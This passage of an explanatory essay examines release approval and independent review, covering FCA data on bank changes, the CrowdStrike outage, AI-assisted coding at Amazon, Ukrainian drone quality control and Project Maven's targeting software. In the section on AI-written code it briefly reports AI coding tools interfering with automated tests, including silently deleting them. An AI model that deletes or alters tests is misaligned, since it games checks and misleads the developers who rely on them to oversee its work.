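| Hours of faulty service per year | 110 | 1,670 |

Elite teams have a far lower failure rate and spend far less time providing faulty service, but they have about 30 times as many failed releases. In the previous section's harm model, they cause less harm overall unless the start of a fault does as much harm as about 15 further hours of it. The comparison is rough because it treats every failure as equally serious. A release containing months of work may fail more badly than one containing an afternoon's work.

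### What happened to a million changes at financial firms?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, had better data in one respect, because it could use records of changes instead of relying on employees' estimates of how often releases went wrong. For a review published in February 2021, it analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms had made in 2019, and supplemented the records with questionnaires and workshops.

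According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. That amounted to 13,767 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. The rate was 3.8% for changes that firms classed as major and 1.5% for emergency changes. Major changes caused about 2,600 incidents, nearly a fifth of the total. These rates would all fall in the lowest band on DORA's questionnaire, so a DORA survey of the same firms might have found no differences between them.

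Failed changes caused a disproportionate share of serious incidents. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) quotes the FCA's finding that changes were the root cause of 7.4% of all incidents affecting customers, but 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity.

Major changes were also the ones that firms sent to their change advisory boards (CABs). The boards approved more than 90% of the changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). Johnston's employer, Kosli, sells software that automates such controls. Most firms had nevertheless told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess risky changes.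 The law firm Osborne Clarke thought they were probably overconfident.

A board that approves most changes may still prevent incidents. If it rejects 100 of 1,000 major changes at random, it prevents about four incidents, because 3.8% of major changes cause one. If it chooses well, it might prevent dozens. The approval rate is 90% in both cases, and because the rejected changes are never released, nobody learns which would have caused incidents. Some developers may also withdraw or improve a weak change because they expect questions. The FCA suggested that boards might work more like flight control, keeping changes from interfering with one another, than like inspectors. But if a board never rejects a change or demands a correction, it is hard to see how it catches errors.

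Emergency changes often skip the usual checks, as HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) points out, yet they failed less than half as often as major changes. This comparison is not fair evidence against boards, because major changes are more complex and harder to break into small parts. The FCA was not sure why emergency changes did so well, but it mentioned that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency and that an incident is often already open.

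Other findings favoured the DevOps approach. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had a higher success rate, as did firms that automated more of the release process. Among firms that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process. Workshop participants did not want to abolish boards, though, and suggested choosing members more carefully so that somebody would check the changes thoroughly.

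Some of the FCA's findings complicate the case against control. Firms whose governance arrangements for changes had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements, and the FCA also associated strong governance and risk management with success. This suggests that the firms that did well had settled rules. It doesn't show that the boards that rejected nothing were useful, because governance covers much more than a board, including who is accountable for a change and how a firm tracks its risks.

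Familiarity with the approval process may matter as much as its strictness. In DORA's 2019 survey, people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be on an elite team. A firm that has used the same rules for years has had time to teach them and remove the pointless steps. Reverse causation is possible here too, because a firm is likely to replace its governance after a bad failure.

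### Why did CrowdStrike's checks miss a fault that crashed millions of computers?

A change failure rate gives every failed release the same weight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. The crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations. In CrowdStrike's change failure rate for the year, that update would count as one failure, the same as an update that slowed a web page for ten minutes.

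Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company quickly withdrew the file, 78 minutes after releasing it. But this did not repair computers already stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days after the release.

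The fault dated from February. CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Between new versions of the sensor, the company sends small files that describe the latest methods of attack. A new type of entry in these files had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble for months because the last field of every entry held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value.

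On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent two new entries, one of which required a specific value in the 21st and last field. The sensor's list held only 20 values, so the sensor read past the end of it and crashed. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

Several checks had failed to reveal the mismatch. Staff had chosen 12 automated test cases for the new type of entry, all with a wildcard in the last field. A stress test also passed. A separate program checked the July file before release, but it was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The checks missed the mismatch for related reasons, and more checks built on the same assumption would not have helped.

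Outside testing also missed the fault. CrowdStrike puts each new version of its Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification programme, using the files current at the time. No file before July used the 21st field, so certification was unlikely to expose the problem. The programme also didn't cover the files that CrowdStrike sent between versions, which the company regarded as configuration data rather than code. CrowdStrike could therefore change how a certified program behaved on millions of computers without another certification.

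A change advisory board would probably have approved CrowdStrike's update, because the tests had passed and earlier files of the same type had worked. A technically independent reviewer who designed new tests might have asked what happened when the last field contained something other than a wildcard. Sending the file to a small group of computers first would have limited the damage even if every reviewer had missed the fault, but CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages.

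CrowdStrike now releases content updates for its sensor in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install them. It has also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its input list. The company hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its process from development to release.

CrowdStrike sends these files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, so the failure is not a simple argument for slower releases. A long review could leave customers open to a new attack. The company also collects data continuously from its customers' machines to improve detection, but that data could reveal the fault only after it occurred, when the file was already on millions of computers.

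### Does AI-written code make releases less stable?

AI has weakened the link between speed and reliability that DORA's advice relied on. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, whereas in 2024 it had been associated with slower delivery. In both years, it was also associated with less stable delivery. DORA measures instability by the change failure rate and the share of releases that are unplanned responses to a problem.

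DORA attributes the result to teams learning to produce more code with AI without yet adapting the systems that are supposed to catch its faults. Alternatively, the code itself may be worse, or AI may encourage larger changes that are harder to review. The survey has the same weaknesses as its predecessors, including reliance on self-reports, and coding tools have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Still, DORA has long argued that speed and stability support each other, so it had little reason to look for a result like this.

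Peer review will probably become harder when agents write much of the code. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code, according to The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*. A colleague who used to review one person's work may now have to review the output of several agents. If another model does the review, it may miss the same errors. Automated tests don't fully solve the problem, because agents can interfere with them. Gene Kim, who co-wrote *Accelerate*, is enthusiastic about coding with AI but reports in the 2025 foreword that it has silently deleted tests. A team that relies on tests instead of an outside reviewer needs to make sure that whoever writes a change, human or AI, cannot remove tests unnoticed.

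### Did Amazon bring back senior sign-off?

In March 2026 several news organisations reported that Amazon had begun to restore human approval after failures involving AI. That would be a reversal for the company that made "You build it, you run it" famous. Amazon denied the most widely repeated claim, but there is better evidence for a narrower one.

Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The *Financial Times* then reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told *Fortune* it had no such requirement. In its own statement, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with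 AI tools.

Amazon also disputed the role of AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. AI has a larger role in internal documents described by other reporters. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a document for a meeting about the failures listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

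NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, described what that friction might involve. For 90 days, engineers working on 335 critical systems would have to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule depended on the importance of the system and not on whether the engineer had used AI. The reviewers might also be on the engineer's own team, in which case Amazon would have strengthened peer review without restoring external approval.

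Amazon's cloud business had made a similar adjustment after a smaller disruption the previous December. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without their intervention. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reported that Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions, not the AI tool. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review, so that a second person is involved before anyone gets access to the systems that customers use.

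## What has direct contact between drone makers and soldiers done in Ukraine?

Direct contact has let Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers repair some faults within days and keep adapting to Russian jamming. It has not ensured that new drones work when they arrive, and makers learn little from it about people their drones hit by mistake. Ukraine has had a stronger reason than Amazon to let developers and operators manage without outside approval, because a unit under fire may lose soldiers while it waits for an approved repair, whereas a software company that adds a second reviewer mostly loses time.

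Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show the drone's camera feed. Most carry an explosive charge and fly straight into the target. Ukrainian firms made about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

### How does a fault get from the front to the maker?

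*Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) describes what happens in ideal conditions when a ground robot fails near Kupyansk, in eastern Ukraine. The platoon commander messages the manufacturer on Signal, a messaging app, with a 15-second video of the failure and a description of what went wrong. An engineer may answer from the factory or travel to the unit to find the fault. Within days the platoon receives a software patch or a modified part. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk both work at the Snake Island Institute, a defence research centre in Kyiv.

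Other manufacturers respond much more slowly, even though soldiers can message them just as easily. These companies freeze a batch's design for months, test on their own ranges with their own pilots, and release software updates on their own schedule. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say this is because a company that sells mainly to Western governments gains little by improving its product for a Ukrainian platoon.

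Companies that move faster keep engineers close to the fighting. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a network of workshops near the front or inside military units, including repair vans, where company engineers can watch how their systems perform. Some units also design their own equipment. The research laboratory of the 3rd Assault Brigade, in which Honcharuk served, developed a drone with a range of more than 50 kilometres, which a company then mass-produced. For *Speed and Risk* (2026), Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler visited a similar workshop and found that the people who used the drones were often the ones who engineered them.

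Estimates for a full cycle of improvement range from one week to six months. The one-week estimate comes from the founder of TAF Industries, a large drone manufacturer, who was responding to a German competitor's insult. The six-month average comes from the director of a company that makes naval drones. The two estimates may refer to different things, since a software patch takes far less time than a new boat.

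Units can also choose their suppliers, ordering directly from manufacturers with state money through two online systems, Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain. The government planned to make about 70% of its drone purchases through DOT-Chain in 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links*. Units also earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment.

A unit that receives a bad batch can therefore buy elsewhere next time, which gives soldiers some of an inspector's power, but only if better drones are available. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that few fibre-optic drones were truly reliable, that there was always a queue for those, and that the models a unit could get quickly often performed erratically.

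### Why does jamming make a certificate go out of date?

An ordinary FPV drone receives the pilot's commands and sends back video by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Each army changes its drones and jammers in response to the other's.

Before 2024, Russian jammers brought down many Ukrainian drones by attacking the link that carries commands. Schwennesen and colleagues recount that in spring 2024, small teams of Ukrainian programmers spread new software that encrypted the commands and let drones change channels, while running on the same civilian parts. Russian units switched to jamming the video instead. Ukrainian firms then developed relay drones and video transmitters that used higher frequencies. Even a thorough test of the command link in early 2024 would not have shown how a drone coped with the video jamming that followed.

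Both sides also adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that Ukraine's National Guard had raised the share of fibre-optic drones among those it uses from about a fifth to 70%. Executives in Ukraine's defence industry told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation but could now do it in as little as two or three days.

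The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. Those requirements were badly out of date for Ukraine, where Russian jammers easily cut the X2's connection because it used fixed frequencies. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

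But much of what an inspector checks does not depend on the enemy's tactics. A motor attached the wrong way round at the factory will still be wrong a month later. Jamming is a good reason to retest radio links often, but it does not justify skipping checks on motors, receivers and warheads.

### How much has AI guidance improved the drones?

AI offers another way around jamming. The pilot selects a target on the screen and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimated that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, had advised the Ukrainian government. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the figures when the study came out that March, and they are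 probably the most widely known evidence that AI has improved Ukraine's drones.

Bondar interviewed dozens of military officials and manufacturers, and several people from different organisations agreed that the figures were correct, but the figures did not come from a trial. Some of the companies interviewed sell this kind of guidance. A strike could count as successful if the drone landed within a "reasonable radius" of the chosen point, and such a hit might disable a tank without destroying it.

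How much AI improves the success rate depends on the pilot. CSIS described a three- to fourfold improvement, although a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. The same study reports that highly skilled pilots succeeded 30–50% of the time without AI, so reaching 70–80% would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7.

One drone team's records give more detail on flights without AI guidance. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with an FPV team in eastern Ukraine in 2024 and 2025 and kept count of its results. The table shows his figures from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). The last row is the remainder.

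| What happened to the drone after launch | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| It hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| It hit the target but the warhead did not explode | about 10% |
| Another drone's signal interfered with it | at least 3% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | about 3% |
| Other causes, such as pilot error or a dead battery | about 10% |

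The team's success rate fell to 20–30% if it counted missions it had to decline because of weather, technical faults or jamming. Two people can therefore report very different rates for the same team, which is one reason to be careful with CSIS's starting figure of 10–20%.

The records also give a rough estimate of how much AI guidance might have helped. If it had made the drones immune to enemy jamming, and the flights this saved had hit as often as the others, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. That is a large gain, but much less than a threefold one. The real gain could be larger, because AI guidance also corrects some pilot errors and keeps working when a hill blocks the signal.

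AI guidance has become far more common since then. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the number it produced that year. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argued that the technology had since largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance. *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, lists more than 70 AI systems in use and sets a goal of putting AI on every front-line drone. Heavy use suggests that soldiers find the technology valuable, but it does not show how often the drones hit their targets.

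The newer success figures come mostly from people with a product to sell. In April, two Ukrainian companies claimed that a drone with their guidance module was two to four times as effective (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*). According to RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, the first ten launches with that module all hit their targets. Ten launches are too few to show much about the success rate, since a drone with a true rate of 74% would hit all ten targets about one time in 20.

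### How do makers retrain the models?

Developers usually start with a publicly available model that recognises objects in images, then train it further on footage from the war. The defence ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 with video from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were moving. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, that footage and the models trained on it became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and from different angles.

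In the current process, as CSIS describes it, people label the military equipment in the footage according to common rules. A drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its own product, for example in camera type and flying height, and train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system. Avengers tests models on images that are not in the training data, including tanks under anti-drone nets or hidden in bushes. Developers have to retrain their models as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. The Insider reported that in May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said foreign partners could also train their models on Ukraine's battlefield data.

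Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, can be retrained quickly. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound. It then trains the model and updates every listening station remotely.

The ministry's separate test images are a modest form of independent review, because someone other than the manufacturer chooses them. They can reveal that a model mistakes a bush for a tank, but they are less likely to reveal an error that the people labelling the images also made. If those people labelled a civilian van as military, the model would learn the mistake and the test would score it as correct. One Ukrainian guidance system recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but camera images often don't show who is inside.

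### Who checks a drone before delivery?

In June 2025, Ukraine's government stopped requiring state representatives to take part when the military accepts Ukrainian-made tactical drones and jamming equipment, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems*. This removed one outside check. The contractor now issues a quality certificate for each item, guaranteeing that it meets the manufacturer's declared specifications, and is responsible for the certificate's accuracy.

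A further change in March 2026 let manufacturers write and approve those specifications themselves, as the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* explains. One company can now decide what a drone should do, build it and certify that it does so, without any separation of duties. The company breaks its guarantee if it lies on the certificate, but not if it sets itself an easy standard and meets it.

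The government kept more outside scrutiny for ammunition. A manufacturer can skip the demonstration trials only if state representatives took part in earlier trials and approved how the company ran them.

Ukraine's older system used outside inspectors, but they were not reliably independent. Under "military acceptance", which Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union, the defence ministry stationed representatives inside arms factories to check products and approve the calculations that set their price. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, found that these broad powers often made weapons much more expensive, because companies added the expected cost of corruption to their prices. The inspectors did not answer to factory managers, but a bribe could give them a financial interest in approving the factory's work.

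A later law replaced military acceptance with state quality assurance, a system closer to NATO's. The 2025 change therefore exempted drones from the newer system, when there had been little time to see how well it worked.

### How often do new drones turn out to be faulty?

In September 2025, Serhii Sternenko, an activist and volunteer, claimed that as many as 60% of the FPV drones bought under state contracts were faulty or needed extensive rework. He added that more than half of the 2 million drones the government had supplied were in warehouses, unfit for use. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says* (2025) cites his Telegram post for these figures.

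Soldiers' experience makes a high figure plausible. Jajcay estimated that a quarter of his team's drones had a technical fault that kept them from taking off. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive. But these figures measure different things. A brigade may rework a drone that has no fault to suit the frequencies in its area, and a drone that spent six months in transit may be obsolete without being defective.

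The figures cannot show whether the 2025 rule made matters worse. Jajcay left the front before the rule took effect, which means many drones were already faulty under the old rules. Sternenko made his claim roughly three months after the change, but he also said drones took one to six months to reach the troops, so many of those he counted could have gone through the earlier procedure.

Pilots do much of the checking. Jajcay's team usually found faults while preparing a drone for launch. The faults were most often in the receiver for the pilot's commands or in the video transmitter. A software update sometimes fixed the problem. When it didn't, the team often stripped the drone for parts. Pilots therefore do some of the checking after delivery that the Pentagon expects its independent weapons test office to do before a weapon enters full production.

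A fault discovered so late can put soldiers in serious danger. One crew told Ukrainska Pravda that its vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective, and then had to bring them back. Switching on each receiver and transmitter at the factory would probably have caught many of the faults Jajcay described, without delaying deliveries by months.

A kink in the cable or an uneven winding can ruin a fibre-optic drone's flight, and most Ukrainian manufacturers wind the cable on homemade machines. A power cut can spoil a whole batch. One manufacturer thought the only answer was strict quality control, in the factory and immediately before use.

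The most senior critic is Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. In 2026 he complained that his troops had needed six drones, each with a 100-kilogram warhead, to destroy a Russian command post that two should have destroyed. He called poor warheads a constant problem, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. The drones came from the Ukrainian company Fire Point. Its chief designer, Denis Shtilerman, replied that other companies supplied the warheads and that quality control was rigorous, with workers cutting open every twentieth warhead.

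That inspection could still miss a serious problem. If 10 warheads in a batch of 100 were defective and workers opened five at random, the chance that all five were sound would be about 58%. The inspection also would not help if the specification was wrong. Shtilerman said the military had asked for a warhead that could pass through 15 centimetres of concrete intact. A warhead might meet that requirement and still bring down less of a building than Brovdi expected.

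The two critics gave different explanations. Sternenko blamed slow deliveries and the General Staff's control over specifications, and suspected corruption or incompetence. Brovdi accused warhead makers of putting profit first and urged them to communicate directly with combat units. When a drone passes through a state warehouse, the soldier who finds a fault may have no contact at the company that caused it. Even a unit that talks to Fire Point every day may have no contact with the company that made the warhead.

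Brovdi's complaint therefore supports both close contact and better inspection. Close contact is well suited to problems that appear only in battle, such as a new kind of jamming, but a factory test can catch a dead receiver faster and more safely.

### What do the hit counts leave out?

Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, and almost a third of the strikes targeted enemy personnel, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Units earn points for these hits, so they and their suppliers have good reason to care about any fault that makes a drone miss. The total excludes drones that failed. It can also overstate how useful the hits were; for example, most of Jajcay's flights were against targets that another weapon had already struck.

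The total also doesn't show how many strikes hit the wrong people. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian forces attack civilians with drones significantly more often than Ukrainian forces do, and concluded that many of the Russian attacks appeared deliberate. But that comparison doesn't give a rate of mistaken strikes, and neither do Jajcay's records. The records show that more than half of the drones failed to hit and explode as intended, but not where those drones came down or whether they hurt anyone.

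A pilot who mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one will not know to report the error to the manufacturer, and civilians, like most outsiders affected, cannot easily report it either. Harm to Ukrainian troops is easier to notice, but soldiers may still not know which drone or fault caused it.

Schwennesen and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes. Jamming can degrade the video just when a pilot has to decide quickly. Units sometimes modify a drone immediately before using it, so it may no longer behave like the reviewed version. If it hits the wrong target, the designer, the person who modified it, the pilot and the commander may each be partly responsible. The researchers also found that reviews after missions had not kept up with the pace of change.

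AI guidance makes one of these problems harder. While the radio link works, the pilot can still make small corrections. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues on its own, so it hits more often, but the pilot can no longer call it off. The module in the ten-launch test takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for someone to walk into its path.

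Ukraine had good reason not to wait for peacetime approval. At the rate in Jajcay's records, a unit that launched 100 drones a week would lose about 400 to enemy jamming during a 90-day review of a software fix. Those drones would cost around $200,000, and the soldiers they might have protected matter far more. Schwennesen and colleagues point out that the law of armed conflict requires the precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, and that a country fighting for its survival can reasonably accept risks that others should not. They advise other countries not to copy Ukraine's tolerance for risk.

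But some checks would not delay repairs. Ukraine already has video of every hit it counts, so people outside the units and companies involved could review a random sample. If 1% of all the hits had struck the wrong target, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of those mistakes. The reviewers would not recognise every one, and they would learn nothing about drones that missed, but they could find errors that neither the pilot nor the manufacturer had any reason to report.

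## What did engineers working beside soldiers change in Project Maven?

Engineers working beside the American soldiers who find and fire at targets made the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for choosing targets, faster and easier to use. They also helped improve an algorithm that performed worse when the weather changed. The most detailed study of their work contains no figures on whether targeting became more accurate. When an American missile hit an Iranian school in February 2026, the error was in a record that an intelligence agency had kept for years, rather than in the engineers' work.

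### What is the Maven Smart System?

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team under Marine colonel Drew Cukor to bring AI into military operations. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and satellite images added to the backlog. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main industry partner.

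The Maven Smart System is the software platform that Palantir built for Project Maven. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select one, compare the distance, time and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. This work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Language models also summarise documents and answer questions. Claude, whose maker Anthropic is now in dispute with the Pentagon, did this when the war with Iran began.

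Cukor said that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that did all the collecting would let an analyst study each target for about 33 times as long, or study about 33 times as many targets for the same time each. Commanders decide how analysts use the saved time.

### How did soldiers and engineers develop it?

The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to Maven, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely to operations. He found partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which sends troops to emergencies at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the software through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, setting aside those they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing.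 They began with simulations and later fired live rounds at practice targets.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the research. The study is therefore a well-informed account of a success, but it relies largely on people who had a stake in that success.

Work ran in 90-day cycles. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the project for the corps, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. Companies then built or changed their software, sometimes competing on the same task. At various times the project had two interface designers, two cloud providers and several suppliers of image-recognition algorithms. An exercise soon showed whether the new version worked, and the soldiers' feedback went into the next cycle. ECS Federal, a defence contractor, added and dropped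 companies. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70.

The 90-day cycles matched the schedule of the corps's regular exercises, where a failure did little harm. Probasco regards the exercises as a form of *operational testing*, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions to learn whether it works for its intended use. The cycles were not especially fast, since a Ukrainian drone maker may patch its software within days.

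During the exercises, embedded engineers taught soldiers and marines to use the software and asked which features helped or annoyed them. Palantir's engineers also worked at the corps's base in North Carolina and joined it on several deployments abroad. They believed being there let them improve the system faster. Probasco thinks the contact probably produced the features that officials praised most, such as an intuitive interface and a workflow that fitted the corps's procedures.

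General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged the project by how efficient targeting became. He did not hold developers to milestones for the platform, so they were free to change direction. His focus on efficiency probably also influenced what they improved, because engineers who sit with a targeting team under that pressure will hear about every slow step. Exercises could also measure how often soldiers wrongly accept a school or a hospital as a target, but Probasco reports no such results.

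### Which faults did the contact fix?

Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could do better, so they told the developers, who improved it for a range of weather conditions. Probasco does not say how much performance dropped or how much it then improved. Still, this is the study's clearest example of close contact improving the AI itself. Operators are well placed to find this kind of fault because a reviewer can test an algorithm in snow or haze, but not in every combination of weather, terrain and camera that a corps will meet.

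But the soldiers needed a way to notice the fault. When an algorithm misses a tank in fog, no box appears on the screen, so the user learns of the miss only by finding the tank some other way. The organisers of an exercise have a list of where they put the targets, but nobody has one in a war. An analyst who relies on the software to pick out important images may never open the one that shows the tank.

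Operators also sometimes switched off an algorithm without a developer's help when they saw it becoming less accurate. Probasco calls this justified scepticism, unlike the early distrust of soldiers who thought AI was useless for artillery. Switching off a faulty algorithm can cut the time its errors affect operations from weeks to minutes, but this is only practical if people can take over the work. The corps was using the software to manage with far fewer people.

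### What does the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measure?

According to Probasco, the corps needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000. The larger cell handled urgent targets during the Iraq war that began in 2003, and many regard it as the most efficient targeting cell in American military history. CSIS called the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's effect on productivity.

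The comparison measures speed and staffing. Probasco does not explain how anyone scored the two cells' performance, and gives no error rate for either. The Iraq cell was also working in a war, while the corps was mostly demonstrating its abilities in exercises. The staffing figures don't show whether the smaller team made more or fewer mistakes. A small team with good software might make fewer than a large one passing messages between eight systems, or it might make more because fewer people look at each target.

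Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to strike a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or less if more than one person had to review each one. CSIS says the software can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. That is possible, since people used to spend much of the time it saves gathering data. But measuring speed can't show whether rigour and judgement were preserved, which would require counting wrong decisions.

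### Who tested the algorithms?

A separate company, MORSE Corporation, had the job of testing the software continuously during development. Probasco cites a 2022 announcement in which MORSE said the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon office, had selected it for an AI testing effort worth up to $250 million.

MORSE seems to have had some of the independence that the National Academies described. It worked alongside the companies that supplied data and software, but its job was not to build the product. If a Pentagon testing contract funded it, the developers could not cut its budget. Its managerial independence is harder to judge, because Probasco describes its process as support for the development cycle and does not report the results or whether MORSE could stop a release.

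Testing within each cycle lets testers examine a version before the next one replaces it. But like embedded reviewers, they also share the developers' deadlines and may come to share their assumptions. How well MORSE resisted that pressure would depend on whom it reported to and what happened when it found a serious fault.

The Pentagon's inspector general, who is more clearly independent, examined other parts of the programme. A 2022 report covered Maven's contracts, and a 2023 report covered the cybersecurity of a network that its companies used. In the first, the inspector general praised the team's contract management and mainly asked it to document its methods better. Even an independent review of contracts cannot show whether an algorithm mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

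### How did a school remain on the target list?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified by name 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March, American military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible.

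The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once been part of the base. A fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still listed the building as a military site. Officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike.

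The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement was years late.

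Commanders lacked the one note that explained what had changed in Minab, but they knew enough from more general warnings to ask for another check. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

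American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it was unclear whether anyone had started the vetting process.

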